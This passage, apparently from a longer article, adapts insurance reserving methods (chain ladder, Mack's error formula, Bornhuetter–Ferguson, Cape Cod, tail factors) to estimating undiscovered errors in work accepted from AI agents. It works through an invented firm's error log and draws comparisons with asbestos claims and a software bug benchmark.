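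The firm estimates σ²(k) from how much the older cohorts' growth ratios differ. It takes each ratio's distance from f(k), squares it, multiplies by the cohort's count at age k, adds up the results and divides by the number of ratios minus one. For the first step this gives 0.235 and for the second 0.063. The last step has only one ratio and therefore no spread to measure. Mack's rule is to continue the downward trend: 0.063² ÷ 0.235, or 0.017. For cohort D the formula then gives:

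| Step | f(k) | σ²(k) | Squared error from chance in the outcome | Squared error from the factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 1 to 2 | 1.747 | 0.235 | 61 | 42 |
| Age 2 to 3 | 1.273 | 0.063 | 18 | 23 |
| Age 3 to 4 | 1.111 | 0.017 | 5 | 16 |

The terms sum to about 164, and the square root of that is 12.8. The firm should therefore expect about 191 more errors in cohort D, with a standard error of about 13. The same calculation gives standard errors of 6 for C and 2 for B. The standard error for all three cohorts together is 17, more than the 14 it would be if the estimates were independent, because the cohorts share factors. If f(3) is too low, all three estimates are too low.

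A standard error of 13 on a forecast of 191 is very small for only ten numbers, mainly because the numbers are invented. People who make up a triangle to illustrate a method tend to make the cohorts behave alike. Here, the first-step ratios for A, B and C lie within 7% of each other. The standard error measures how much such ratios disagree, so similar cohorts make it small.

Mack's insurance triangles are much rougher. One uses claims data that Taylor and Ashe published in 1983, one is the reinsurance triangle described above, and one covers mortgage guarantees, which pay lenders when borrowers default.

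| Triangle | Cohorts | Growth ratios at the first step | Estimated reserve | Standard error | Newest cohort's reserve | Its standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor–Ashe | 10 | 2.6 to 4.6 | $18.7 million | 13% | $4.6 million | 29% |
| Liability reinsurance | 10 | 1.6 to 40 | $52.1 million | 52% | $16.3 million | 150% |
| Mortgage guarantee | 9 | 2.2 to 25 | $14.5 million | 26% | $1.6 million | 133% |
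| Invented AI errors | 4 | 1.7 to 1.8 | 271 errors | 6% | 191 errors | 7% |

Mack described the Taylor–Ashe data as relatively regular, yet the standard error for the newest year is almost a third of the estimate. In the mortgage data, the newest year starts from $13,121 of claims, which the factors multiply by about 127. A range of two standard errors either side of that estimate would include large negative amounts, which makes no sense. Mack recommended assuming a lognormal distribution, which is skewed and cannot go below zero, when the standard error exceeds half the estimate. On that basis there is an 80% chance that the newest year's outstanding claims lie between about $0.3 million and $3.6 million, so the insurer still knows little about how much it will owe.

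These triangles record money, so a few very large claims can shift a whole row. Error counts should be steadier, but how much steadier depends on how errors arise. A different model of the same triangle is useful for judging this.

### A Poisson model that gives the same answer

A Poisson distribution describes the number of events in a period when they happen independently of each other. The model assumes that the number of errors newly found in cohort i at age k follows a Poisson distribution with mean m(i) × p(k). The row effect m(i) is the expected eventual total of errors found in cohort i. The column effect p(k) is the share of those errors that people find at age k, and the shares add up to 1.

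Fitting this model to the triangle by maximum likelihood (choosing the values that make the observed data most probable) gives exactly the chain-ladder estimates. This is because, as Hardy showed, the best-fitting m(i) for each row must satisfy m(i) × (share found so far) = errors found so far. For cohort D, m(i) is 130 ÷ 0.405, or 321 again.

Actuaries argued during the 1990s over whether this makes the Poisson model "the" model behind the chain ladder. Mack and Venter (1999), in *A Comparison of Stochastic Models that Reproduce Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates*, held that it does not, because the Poisson model and Mack's model imply different reserves once the true parameters are known. Suppose the firm knew to expect 120 errors from cohort D by the end of December and 177 afterwards, but actually found 130 by the end of December. In the Poisson model, later discoveries are independent of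 earlier ones, so the firm should still expect 177 more. In Mack's model, later discoveries are proportional to the actual count, so it should expect 191 more. The estimates coincide in practice only because the firm doesn't know the 120 and has to estimate it from the 130.

In *Which Stochastic Model is Underlying the Chain Ladder Method?*, Mack (1994) chose between the models by asking whether a surprising early count predicts later ones. A high early count is a sign of more to come if an agent misread a template and spoiled work throughout the quarter, but not if one customer happened to check a batch of invoices sooner than usual. Mack's model fits the first case.

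Other models with row and column effects don't reproduce the chain ladder. One that was popular in the 1980s and 1990s used logarithms of the new claims in each cell. In one cell of the reinsurance triangle, the total fell by $103,000, and a negative number has no logarithm. Mack tried several adjustments to that cell. The logarithmic model gave a reserve of $102 million, $107 million or $191 million depending on the adjustment, while the chain ladder's reserve stayed between $51 million and $53 million. The same problem would often arise with error logs, because old cohorts can go a quarter with no new finds, and zero has no logarithm either.

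Engler and Lindskog (2024), in *Mack's estimator motivated by large exposure asymptotics in a compound Poisson setting*, partly reconciled the two sides. They showed that Mack's standard-error formula still works approximately when claims follow a Poisson model that contradicts his assumptions, provided there are enough claims. In 100,000 simulated triangles, the average of Mack's estimate almost matched the average of the true squared error. But even their smaller simulations had roughly 10,000 claims per accident year, and the invented firm has a few hundred errors per cohort, so the approximation will be less accurate for the firm.

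By their formulas, σ²(k) should be about f(k) × (f(k) − 1) if errors turn up independently, which is 1.31 for the first step and 0.35 for the second. The invented triangle gives 0.235 and 0.063, both less than a fifth of those values. With these Poisson values, cohort D's standard error is about 31 instead of 13. For a firm with counts of this size, the estimate is therefore 191 give or take 60, even if nothing else goes wrong. That range easily covers the gap between D's corrected error rate of 9.4% and A's 10.0%, so the firm has no good evidence that its agents improved.

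A real log could also look this smooth by luck. With so few cohorts, the estimates of σ² are very noisy, and by a rough calculation about one Poisson triangle in twenty would show as little variation at both steps. A team that gets a very small standard error from three or four cohorts should compare it with the Poisson figure and use the larger one.

The Poisson figure is closer to a minimum. Hardy notes that claims data, whether counts or amounts, typically vary more than a Poisson model allows. Errors with a shared cause do too. If errors came in groups of four that were always found together, Engler and Lindskog's formula would multiply σ² by four and double D's standard error to about 61.

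### What the calculation leaves out

The chain-ladder formulas don't use the number of tasks. Cohort D's 130 known errors would give the same estimate of 191 hidden ones whether the cohort had 3,400 tasks or 34,000. Harnau and Nielsen (2017), in *Over-dispersed age-period-cohort models*, describe the data for this family of methods as tables "without measures of exposure". That is convenient when nobody recorded the exposure (here, the number of tasks), but the invented firm did. Cohorts A, B and C together showed errors in 4.0% of their tasks at age 1, which suggests that D should have shown 136. Mack pointed out that an actuary with a measure of volume could use older cohorts in the estimate this way, and that the chain ladder doesn't.

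The omission does the most harm when the newest count is very small. If the latest cohort has no known errors, every projection multiplies zero by some factor, so the method estimates zero hidden errors with a standard error of zero, which Mack said "obviously makes no sense". Suppose the invented firm tries a new model on 20 tasks. At its usual rate, those tasks contain about two errors, and there is a 44% chance that the firm will have found none by the end of the first quarter. In that case, the chain ladder would estimate that the new model made no errors, with no uncertainty.

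The triangle also leaves out anything else the firm knows. The firm may have tested the new model on sample tasks before adopting it, moved its agents from drafting emails to writing database migrations, or sent the two people who usually catch mistakes on leave in December. None of this changes the triangle until the errors are reported, months later.

Mack stated that his formula doesn't cover such cases. He wrote that the standard errors reflect chance and the limits of the data, but not the possibility that "the model chosen can be wrong" or that the future will not resemble the past. His extreme example was asbestos, which no standard error calculated from earlier claims would have allowed for. Cohort D's 13 and the more cautious 31 both depend on errors in December's work coming to light at the same pace as errors in January's.

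## The Bornhuetter–Ferguson method: starting from an expected error rate

The chain ladder estimates a cohort's hidden errors from the errors already found in it. The Bornhuetter–Ferguson method starts from the number of errors the firm expected before it looked at the cohort. It uses the error log only to work out what share of those errors should still be undiscovered.

### The formula

A firm that accepts E tasks and expects errors in a proportion r of them expects E × r errors in total. Let G be the product of the development factors the cohort still has to go through. As in the chain ladder, the share found so far is 1 ÷ G, which leaves 1 − 1 ÷ G:

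hidden errors = exposure × expected error rate × (1 − 1 ÷ G)

The ultimate is the number of errors found so far plus this estimate of hidden errors. The formula for hidden errors does not use the number found so far, which accounts for every difference between this method and the chain ladder.

For the invented firm, 10% is a natural first choice of expected error rate because cohort A reached 10% after four quarters. The factors come from the chain ladder.

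| Cohort | Tasks | Expected errors | G | Share not yet found | Hidden errors | Chain-ladder estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 100 | 1.000 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1,500 | 150 | 1.111 | 10.0% | 15 | 15 |
| C | 2,250 | 225 | 1.414 | 29.3% | 66 | 65 |
| D | 3,400 | 340 | 2.471 | 59.5% | 202 | 191 |

The total is about 283 hidden errors, compared with 271 from the chain ladder. The two estimates are close because the number of errors logged so far is close to what a 10% error rate implies. At that rate, cohort D should have had about 138 logged errors by the end of December, and it had 130.

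For the trial of a new model on 20 tasks, the chain ladder estimated zero hidden errors. The Bornhuetter–Ferguson method estimates 1.2, which is 59.5% of the two expected errors, even if nobody has found any.

### The 1972 example

Bornhuetter and Ferguson illustrated the method with invented accounts for the end of 1971. They assumed that claims for that year would be 95% of the $8 million in premiums after commission, or $7.6 million. The remaining factors, 1.415, 1.130 and 1.032, multiply to 1.650. Dividing 1 by 1.650 gives the share reported, 60.6%, which leaves 39.4% of the $7.6 million, or $2,994,000, still to emerge. The same steps gave $1,012,000 for 1970 and $206,000 for 1969, for a total reserve of $4,212,000.

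Applying the same factors to the reported claims gives $2,763,000 for 1971 and about $3.7 million in all. The gap between the two methods comes entirely from the expected ratio of 95%. Reported claims for 1971 were on track to reach about 88% of premiums, and the same calculation gives no more than 87% for any of the five earlier years. Bornhuetter and Ferguson acknowledged that a lower ratio would bring the methods closer together. They advised choosing a high ratio when the right one is hard to judge, but not one so high that the tax authorities would object.

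A deliberately high rate makes sense for a reserve, where running short is worse than overshooting, but it would mislead a team that wants to know whether its agents are improving. The newest work would look worst, because the youngest cohort's estimate depends most on the assumed rate.

Bornhuetter and Ferguson argued for using expected losses when data are thin, because the factor also multiplies any exceptionally large claim, and they thought one chance event should not change the reserve that much. They also recommended the method for new lines and for unusual lines where claims take a long time to emerge. In a stable line, they argued, the expected ratio is predictable enough that both methods should give the same answer, so an actuary loses little by using expected losses "when in doubt".

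### A cohort with half the expected errors

Suppose the firm had found only 65 errors in cohort D by the end of December, instead of 130. The development factors would not change, so the chain-ladder estimate of D's hidden errors would halve to about 96. The Bornhuetter–Ferguson estimate would stay at 202.

Hugh White, who reviewed the 1972 paper a year later, posed the same problem in the other direction. In his example, reported claims for the current year are 8% higher than the expected losses imply. The actuary could reduce the reserve, because claims are probably coming in faster than usual; leave it alone, because the excess is probably chance, such as one large claim; or raise it, because the expected losses were probably too low. White thought all three answers were reasonable, but none was satisfactory without further investigation.

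For cohort D with 65 known errors, the three answers are:

| Assumption | Hidden errors | Total errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expected total of 340 is right | 275 | 340 | 10.0% |
| The expected number still to come is right (Bornhuetter–Ferguson) | 202 | 267 | 7.9% |
| The usual share has been found (chain ladder) | 96 | 161 | 4.7% |

The chain ladder estimate is right if the agents made half as many errors of every kind as the firm expected. People would then have found the usual 40% of them, so both the known and the hidden errors would be half the expected number.

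The first answer is right if the agents made as many errors as before and people found them more slowly. Perhaps the two employees who usually catch mistakes were away in December. The errors they would have caught are still in the work, so more errors than usual are hidden.

The Bornhuetter–Ferguson answer is right if the shortfall affects only the errors that people find early. Suppose that in October the firm began running an automated test on work before accepting it. The test stops the obvious errors, which somebody would otherwise have found within weeks, and lets the subtle ones through. The log for D would show far fewer errors, but those that take months to surface would be as common as before. If the column recording who or what found each error shows that the usual automated finds have disappeared while customers complain at the same rate, this explanation is the most likely of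 the three.

A low count could also be due to luck, and then the Bornhuetter–Ferguson estimate is again the right one. Brosius proved this in *Loss Development Using Credibility* (1993) for a Poisson model with a known mean, in which late reports are independent of early ones. In his example, an insurer expects four claims a year, half of them reported by year end. At year end it should expect two more, whether it has received none or five. Doubling the reported count, as a chain ladder would, is right on average but has twice the mean squared error (the average squared gap between estimate and outcome) of the Bornhuetter–Ferguson estimate.

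Luck is not a plausible explanation for cohort D's low count, however. The firm expected 138 errors by the end of December, but the count was 65. Under a Poisson distribution the count would typically vary by about 12, so the shortfall is about six times the typical variation. For the trial with 20 tasks, luck is the obvious explanation, so the method is safest for small cohorts. In a large cohort, a count far from the expected one is a sign that either the expected rate or the discovery pattern is wrong, and the formula does not adjust for it. This was White's main complaint. He was happy to use expected losses to check whether a reserve was reasonable, but thought that setting the reserve from them ignored most of the available information.

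### Estimating the rate from the log

The 10% rate came from one cohort of 1,000 tasks. A variant called the Cape Cod method estimates the rate from all cohorts together, counting only the part of each cohort's exposure for which errors have had time to surface.

Cohort D has 3,400 tasks, but people should have found only 40.5% of its errors so far, so it counts as 3,400 × 0.405, or 1,376 tasks. On the same basis, C counts as 1,591, B as 1,350 and A as the full 1,000. This "used-up" exposure totals 5,317 tasks, in which the firm has found 520 errors, so the estimated error rate is 520 ÷ 5,317, or 9.8%. The firm has yet to find the errors in the other 2,833 tasks' worth of exposure. At 9.8%, there are about 277 of them, which is between the other two methods' estimates of 271 and 283.

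If only 65 errors had been found in D, the estimated rate would fall to 8.6% and the estimate of D's hidden errors to 173. The lower count would change the hidden-error estimate much less than it would change the chain ladder's, because D supplies only a quarter of the used-up exposure.

The method assumes that every cohort has the same underlying error rate. This makes it harder to tell whether the firm's agents have improved, because it pulls the newest cohort's estimate towards the old rate. The firm could calculate the rate from A, B and C alone, which is 9.9%, and then check whether D's known errors are consistent with it.

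The expected error rate should also be per task. Hardy estimated the expected total from a triangle in two ways. The simpler way gave expected claims of 8,669 for every year, although the newest year's premiums were two-thirds larger than the oldest year's. Dividing the claims by premiums first raised the newest year's expected total to 12,728 and the whole reserve from 6,499 to 6,881. A firm that delegates more work every quarter would make the same mistake as the simpler method if it expected the same number of errors each quarter.

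### Weighting the two methods

Hardy shows that the Bornhuetter–Ferguson total is a weighted average of the chain-ladder total and the expected total. The weight on the chain-ladder total is the share of errors found so far. For cohort D with 65 errors, the total is 40.5% of 161 plus 59.5% of 340, which is 267, as in the table above. As a cohort ages, the weight on its own data rises towards 100%.

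That weight depends only on the discovery pattern, so it stays the same whether the 10% rate comes from years of stable records or from a guess. Actuaries use credibility theory to decide how much to trust a group's own data relative to an outside expectation, and several have used it to choose better weights.

The simplest improvement is to apply the Bornhuetter–Ferguson formula twice. The first pass gives a total of 267 for cohort D. Using 267 as the expected total in the second pass gives 267 × 59.5%, or 159 hidden errors, which is between the earlier estimates of 202 and 96. In *Credible Claims Reserves* (2000), Mack found that under a simple statistical model this mixture of the two estimates almost always has a smaller mean squared error than either one. Gunnar Benktander published the method in 1976, Esa Hovinen proposed it again in 1981, and Walter Neuhaus published it again in 1992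 without knowing about the others.

In 1986 Robbin, in *A Bayesian Credibility Formula for IBNR Counts*, found weights for all three of White's answers. Let n be the expected total, s the standard deviation that expresses the firm's doubt about n, F the expected share found, and v the variance that expresses its doubt about F. The weights are in proportion to:

- (n² + s²) × v for keeping the expected total
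- F² × s² for the chain ladder
- n × F for Bornhuetter–Ferguson

Doubt about the expected rate therefore shifts weight towards the chain ladder, while doubt about the discovery pattern shifts it towards the expected total. If the firm doubts neither, the Bornhuetter–Ferguson estimate gets all the weight. The table applies this weighting to cohort D with 65 known errors, using standard deviations of 3 percentage points for the 10% rate and 5 points for the 40.5% share.

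| The firm doubts | Estimated hidden errors in D |
|---|---|
| Neither figure | 202 |
| The error rate | 104 |
| The share found | 252 |
| Both | 129 |

With the same log and the same expected rate, the estimate of hidden errors can range from 104 to 252, so the firm's confidence in its two inputs matters more here than the choice of method. The firm can set s from how much error rates varied among older cohorts and v from how much their discovery patterns varied, but with four cohorts both values are little better than guesses.

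Brosius worked through a case similar to a change of AI model. A state has just restricted lawsuits over car injuries, and an insurer expects the reform to cut its losses from $20 million to $12 million. It also expects 75% of losses to be reported by year end, up from 62%. Reported losses should therefore be $9 million, but only $6 million has come in. The reform may have saved more than expected, or the claims staff may be slow with the new rules. The chain ladder estimate of total losses would be $8 million, compared with the original expectation of $12 million.

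Brosius assumed a standard deviation of $3 million for the total and 14 points for the share reported. These assumptions give the chain ladder a weight of 63% and produce an estimate of $9.5 million. Reducing the standard deviation of the share to 10 points lowers the estimate to $8.9 million, and reducing that of the total to $2 million raises it to $10.3 million. A firm that has just switched to a new model could make the same calculation while its first cohort is still young.

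### Where an expected rate could come from

A firm that delegates work to AI agents has several possible sources for an expected error rate, but all are weaker than the premiums and years of claims an insurer uses to estimate its expected loss ratio.

**Random audits.** The firm can pick accepted tasks at random and have somebody check them thoroughly. This is probably the best source, because the sample comes from the firm's own work. But thorough checks are expensive, and small samples give imprecise estimates. If an auditor checks 200 tasks and finds 20 with errors, the standard error on the 10% rate is about 2 points. That alone gives the estimate of D's 202 hidden errors a standard error of about 43.

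The error rate and the share found have to refer to the same set of errors, and they may not if an audit also finds errors that would never have surfaced in ordinary use. Suppose the audit shows errors in 15% of tasks, but only two-thirds of those errors would ever surface. The share found comes from the log, so it describes only those two-thirds. Putting 15% into the formula gives 304 hidden errors for cohort D. That is more than the roughly 202 errors still to surface, but fewer than all the hidden errors, since 15% of 3,400 is 510 and people have found only 130.

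A firm can plant known errors in accepted work and count how many are found. If 40 of 100 are found within a quarter, then finding 130 real errors suggests a total of about 325. But this measures how well people find errors, and it gives an error rate only when combined with the cohort's own count, so it is closer to a chain ladder than to an independent expectation. Planted errors are also likely to be easier to find than real ones, which have already got past a reviewer. That would make the share found look too high and the estimate of hidden errors too low. The firm also has to make sure it removes the planted errors afterwards.

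**Earlier models.** The error rate of last year's agents on the same kind of work costs nothing to obtain and is fairly precise. It is a good guide as long as the agents and the work stay the same, but many firms change both several times a year.

**Benchmarks.** A new model often comes with scores on standard sets of tasks, which are available before the firm has delegated any work to it. These scores measure how often the model fails, but the firm needs to know what share of the work it accepts is faulty. Suppose a model fails on 300 of 1,000 tasks. If reviewers reject 200 of the failures, 100 of the 800 accepted tasks are faulty, or 12.5%. If they reject 270, 30 of the 730 accepted tasks are faulty, or 4.1%. The firm's tasks will also differ from the benchmark's.

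**Published defect rates** come from other people's code and reviewers, and usually cover a fixed period after the work was merged. For example, 4.5% of merged agent pull requests received a verified fix within 30 days. To use that figure as an expected rate, a firm would have to divide it by the share of bugs that surface within 30 days, which it probably doesn't know.

Whichever source it uses, the firm should write down the expected rate before looking at the new cohort's errors. Someone who has already seen that D has only 65 errors can easily find reasons why 5% was the right expectation.

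### When exposure and losses move apart

In another 1973 review of Bornhuetter and Ferguson's paper, Warren Cooper objected to premiums as a measure of exposure. Two profitable years had put insurers under pressure to cut their prices. Cooper expected the cost of claims to fall too, but by less, because competition pushes price changes too far. A reserve calculated from premiums would then shrink too much. He still accepted expected loss ratios where data were too scarce for anything else.

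This problem can be serious, because an insurer that charges too little then also sets aside too little, and Hardy notes that both put its solvency at risk. A study by the reinsurance broker JLT Re concluded that inadequate reserves after periods of low prices were the main cause of failures and near-failures among American property and casualty insurers between 1969 and 2014 (reported in Carrier Management, 2016).

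A firm would make almost the same mistake if it measured its AI exposure by what it pays for the service. If the provider halved its prices, the firm's estimate of hidden errors would halve too, even though the work and its errors had not changed. Counting tasks avoids this problem, but a task count is reliable only while the mix of tasks stays the same, and people tend to give better models harder work. If agents wrote single functions in January and now build whole features, far more can go wrong in 3,400 tasks now than in 3,400 tasks then.

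The expected rate can overreact, as Cooper's prices did. Suppose the firm adopts a new model for cohort D and, impressed by its benchmark scores, halves the expected rate to 5%. The formula now gives 101 hidden errors. If the new model is no better on the firm's own work, the firm will still have logged 130 errors by the end of December, nearly twice the 69 that a 5% rate implies. The Bornhuetter–Ferguson estimate of hidden errors will stay at 101, while the chain ladder's will be 191. The firm would notice the discrepancy only if it compared the number of errors found with the number expected by then.

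Cooper wanted insurers to use direct measures of exposure wherever they had realistic ones. For AI work these might be the number of invoices processed, or the hours a person would have needed for the same job. A firm could also keep a separate count and expected rate for each kind of task, so that a shift towards harder work raises the expected total. It can't divide the work very finely, though. Bornhuetter and Ferguson quoted another actuary's comparison of insurance statistics to a crumbly cake, which can be sliced in any one direction but falls apart if sliced in several at once. Cohort A's 100 errors, split across five kinds of task and four ages, would average five per cell.

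## Errors found very late or never

The chain-ladder and Bornhuetter–Ferguson calculations both treat cohort A as finished because the triangle stops at age 4. If someone finds another error in A's work next year, the estimates for B, C and D are too low as well, because they use A's last factor.

### The tail factor

Actuaries allow for growth after the last age in the triangle by multiplying every ultimate by a tail factor, a number above 1. The triangle has no data for that period, so they have to extrapolate. *The Standard Error of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates* (Mack, 1999) describes one way. The actuary subtracts 1 from each development factor to get the growth at each step, takes logarithms, fits a straight line to them and extends it to later ages. The tail factor is the product of the extrapolated development factors. This method assumes that growth shrinks by the same proportion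 at every step.

The invented firm's growth was 74.7%, 27.3% and 11.1%. On the fitted line, growth at each step is about 39% of growth at the step before, so the next steps are 4.2%, 1.6%, 0.6% and so on. Together they give a tail factor of 1.07. That adds 55 errors over the four cohorts, seven of them in cohort A, and raises the estimate of hidden errors from 271 to 326.

The straight line is only one possible choice, however. Suppose growth instead falls as a power of age, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Fitted to the same three points, this curve gives factors of 1.78, 1.24 and 1.12, against the observed 1.75, 1.27 and 1.11. The fit is slightly worse, but the difference is well within the noise in counts of this size. The curve's tail factor is 1.57, which gives an estimate of about 720 hidden errors. Three development factors are too few to show which curve is right. Mack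 wrote that the tail factor must be plausible and that the final choice is the actuary's "personal assessment".

He argued that an actuary who can estimate a tail factor should also be able to answer two questions about it. How far might the estimate be from the true average? And how far might a single cohort's own tail be from that average? Call the answers a and b, the tail factor T, and the ultimate before the tail U. The new standard error follows from

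(standard error with tail)² = U² × (a² + b²) + (standard error of U)² × T²

For cohort D, U is 321 and the more cautious standard error, from the Poisson model, is 31. With T at 1.07, about 22 errors would surface late, give or take about 5 by chance, so b is roughly 0.015. If the firm thinks its 1.07 could be off by 0.05, the standard error rises to 37. An error in T moves all four cohorts in the same direction, so being off by 0.05 changes the total by about 40 errors. But the two curves above differ by 0.50, ten times as much, so a firm with this little history has no good reason to choose 0.05.

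Mack's own example was the mortgage-guarantee triangle, whose last three development factors are 1.069, 1.026 and 1.023. He supposed that the actuary expects a tail factor of 1.05, with a at 0.02 and b at 0.03 for a year of average size. As a check, he noted that 1.05 lies between the sixth and seventh observed factors, and that the two errors, a and b, also lie between the errors at those steps. The tail adds about $2.3 million to a reserve of $14.5 million and raises the standard error from roughly $3.8 million to $4.05 million. The oldest year goes from no reserve and no uncertainty to a reserve of $98,000 with a standard error of $107,000.

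This check compares the tail with the steps before it, so it is useful only if late claims come from the same process as early ones.

### Asbestos

American workers handled asbestos in large numbers from the 1940s to the 1970s, and many fell ill decades later. Claims Journal (2004) reported an actuary's explanation that traditional methods don't work for asbestos claims because the delay between exposure and disease is so long and one claim may involve policies from many years. An insurer estimating its late liability claims in 1970 would have extrapolated from past claims that included hardly any for asbestos.

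The rating agency AM Best has published estimates of what asbestos will eventually cost American property and casualty insurers:

| Year of estimate | Ultimate asbestos losses |
|---|---|
| 1997 | $40 billion |
| 2001 | $65 billion |
| 2009 | $75 billion |
| 2012 | $85 billion |
| 2016 | $100 billion |
| 2025 | $100 billion |

Insurance Journal (2001) gives the first two figures. Altonji (2010), in slides for AM Best, attributed the third mainly to annual losses that stayed "stubbornly high". Claims Journal's *A.M. Best Raises U.S. Asbestos Losses Estimate to $85B* (2012) gives the fourth, and Pinsent Masons' *US insurers' expected asbestos liability to increase, says agency* gives the fifth. By then insurers were recognising about $2.1 billion of new losses a year and paying out nearly $2.5 billion. AM Best said there was "no way of knowing where the end is" (Insurance Journal, 2016).

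AM Best's *Best's Special Report* (2025) kept the estimate at $100 billion and calculated that insurers had funded 97% of their combined asbestos and environmental losses. According to the consultancy KCIC, AM Best's figure for 1994 was 33%. Even so, insurers recognised $1.5 billion of asbestos losses in 2024, 37.3% more than in 2023 and the most in five years.

Waiting for more data would not have produced a usable triangle for asbestos claims. *Reserving for Asbestos Liabilities* (2003) explains that an insurer may have no record of the old policies, that the exposure lasted for years and so belongs to no single accident year, and that a payment can't be tied to one policy. AI work could present similar problems. A firm may not have kept its acceptance records, or one agent's faulty template may have spread through a year of other agents' output.

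Actuaries turned to studying exposure. *Measurement of Asbestos Bodily Injury Liabilities* (1997) set out a method based on the policy limits of a sample of policyholders. This was a better method, but it still depended on an uncertain forecast of how many people would fall ill and when. The actuarial firm Milliman describes an influential forecast that William Nicholson and colleagues published in 1982, using employment and disease data. It predicted that asbestos cancers would peak in the early 2000s and then fall sharply until 2030. By 2015, cancer registries were recording many more cases of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, than the forecast had predicted. Carrier Management (2015) called the growing gap the leading cause of new charges to insurers' reserves.

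Software can have faults with a similar delay. Code that mishandles leap years can run correctly from March 2025 until 28 February 2028 and fail the next day, in every cohort at once. No triangle from 2025 would include these failures. To know its risk, a firm would have to follow the asbestos actuaries' approach and look for all the accepted work that handles dates.

### How long software bugs stay in place

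Even ordinary software faults can take years to find. GitHub's *Securing the world's software* (2021), which covers open-source packages up to September 2020, found that a vulnerability typically went undetected for 218 weeks. GitHub noted that this is probably an overestimate, because it counted every version that an advisory listed as possibly affected, and many of those may not have been vulnerable. But the figure covers only vulnerabilities that were eventually disclosed. A triangle of four quarters would miss much of a pattern of delays this long.

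The most detailed recent data come from *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests how well AI agents find bugs. The researchers took copies of 20 open-source Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects from 1 January 2025, then went through the 13,254 commits made from then until 1 July 2026. Rules and AI models picked out the commits that fixed a bug, and an agent with access to each project's history checked whether the bug was already in the January copy. This left 2,457 bugs. One of the researchers labelled 100 of them by hand and rejected 12.

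To estimate how many more bugs from the January copies maintainers will fix, Paina and colleagues fitted three curves to the 17 projects with at least 25 bugs each. They measured time in repairs rather than days, because the number of bug-fixing commits varied from 175 to 378 a month and a quiet month would otherwise look like a shortage of bugs. The curves differ in what they assume about a bug that has survived so far:

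- The exponential gives every remaining bug the same chance of being fixed at each repair, however old it is.
- The Weibull lets that chance rise or fall with time. The fitted version falls slightly.
- The lognormal lets it fall much further, so that some bugs remain for a very long time.

Each project's estimate for a given horizon is the number of its bugs fixed in the 18 months multiplied by F(horizon) ÷ F(18 months), where F is the curve's cumulative share. The ratio is a development factor taken from a smooth curve.

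They tested the curves by fitting them to the first half of each project's repairs and forecasting the second half, in which maintainers fixed 1,049 of the bugs. For the longer horizons, they refitted the curves to the whole period and assumed maintainers would keep up the same pace.

| Curve | Forecast for second half (actual: 1,049) | Fixed within 5 years | Fixed within 10 years | Ever fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
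| Exponential | 928 | 5,195 | 7,197 | 13,030 |
| Weibull | 957 | 5,326 | 7,471 | 15,089 |
| Lognormal | 1,008 | 5,884 | 9,389 | 747,859 |

All three forecasts for the second half were too low, the exponential by 11.6% and the lognormal by 3.9%. The estimates differ by 13% for bugs fixed within five years and by 30% for those fixed within ten, but by a factor of 57 for all the bugs maintainers will ever fix. After 18 months, maintainers had fixed 19% of the eventual total under the exponential curve but 0.3% under the lognormal, whose tail factor (the eventual total divided by the number fixed so far) is about 306.

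The lognormal total can't be right as it stands, because the 17 projects have about 1.1 million lines of code and it implies two bugs for every three lines. The median wait for a bug would be about six million repairs, or some 9,000 years at the pace of the busiest project. Yet the lognormal curve forecast best. Paina and colleagues state that the data put no finite upper limit on the total. They also point out that a curve ending on the last day of the window, with no further fixes, would fit just as well.

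The exponential, the curve with the shortest tail, also lengthened as more data came in. It implies that half the bugs would be gone after about 365 repairs when fitted to the first half of the period, and after about 620 when fitted to the whole period. AM Best's asbestos estimates also rose for almost 20 years.

These figures don't transfer directly to a firm's cohorts. They count time from 1 January 2025, not from when somebody wrote the faulty line, so they cover bugs of all ages, and maintainers had already fixed many of the easy ones. Errors in fresh work should surface faster at first. PROBE also dates repairs, which come after discovery, and people almost certainly wrote most of the code. But a tail factor of 1.07, which leaves few errors to find after the second year, looks optimistic for software.

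It would be sensible for a firm to forecast the errors it will find within, say, three or five years, rather than the ultimate total. That forecast is less sensitive to the curve, and the firm can check it when the date arrives, but it leaves out later errors. Paina and colleagues justify their cut-off by assuming that people find the more relevant bugs earlier, so those found in the distant future don't matter. GitHub's data give this some support, because people disclosed critical vulnerabilities sooner than less severe ones. Asbestos is a counterexample, since some of the last claimants were the sickest and received the largest awards.

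### Work without a claimant

The main limit of both methods, which a better curve would not remove, is that they estimate only the errors that somebody will eventually report. Insurers need only the number of claims that will be reported, because a claim that nobody makes costs them nothing. For serious injuries, that number is also close to the number of injuries, because the injured person knows about the accident and the insurer will pay them for reporting it.

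People who receive a wrong answer from an AI system often don't know it is wrong. For example, an agent might apply the wrong exchange rate to a supplier's invoices, so that the firm overpays by 2% every month. The supplier may not notice either, and has little reason to complain if it does. The firm loses money for as long as the error stays hidden, and the error may never enter the log.

Log data alone cannot show how many such errors there are. Let N be the number of errors in a cohort, p the share that will ever surface, and F(a) the share of those found by age a. The triangle's expected count of errors found by age a is N × p × F(a). If N doubles and p halves, every expected count stays the same. The triangle therefore gives an estimate of N × p, and separating N from p requires a check from outside the log.

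PROBE contains such a check. Besides collecting the bugs that maintainers fixed, Paina and colleagues had AI agents search the January 2025 copies for bugs, giving each session a small group of files. The best configuration found 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers later fixed, and at most 8.1% of the bugs reported by any configuration matched a maintainer's fix. Most of the others were also real. A panel of AI judges, which had to demonstrate each bug with an input a real user could supply, confirmed 85% of the findings in a sample of 100 from each of nine models. One of the researchers graded 180 of these without seeing the panel's verdicts and agreed with the panel on 93% of those that both had decided. For three of the models, the judges confirmed only 64% to 73% of the findings.

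From this they estimated how many real bugs would stay unfixed. About 7% of findings matched a bug fixed within 18 months. The ten-year totals in the table are 2.9 to 3.8 times the 18-month count, so 21% to 27% of findings should match a bug fixed within ten years. If 85% of findings are real, 68% to 75% of the real bugs would still be unfixed after ten years. This assumes that maintainers keep to their current pace, though receiving thousands of findings from agents might change it. It also assumes that agents find early-fixed and late-fixed bugs equally often, and a statistical test showed no clear evidence of a difference.

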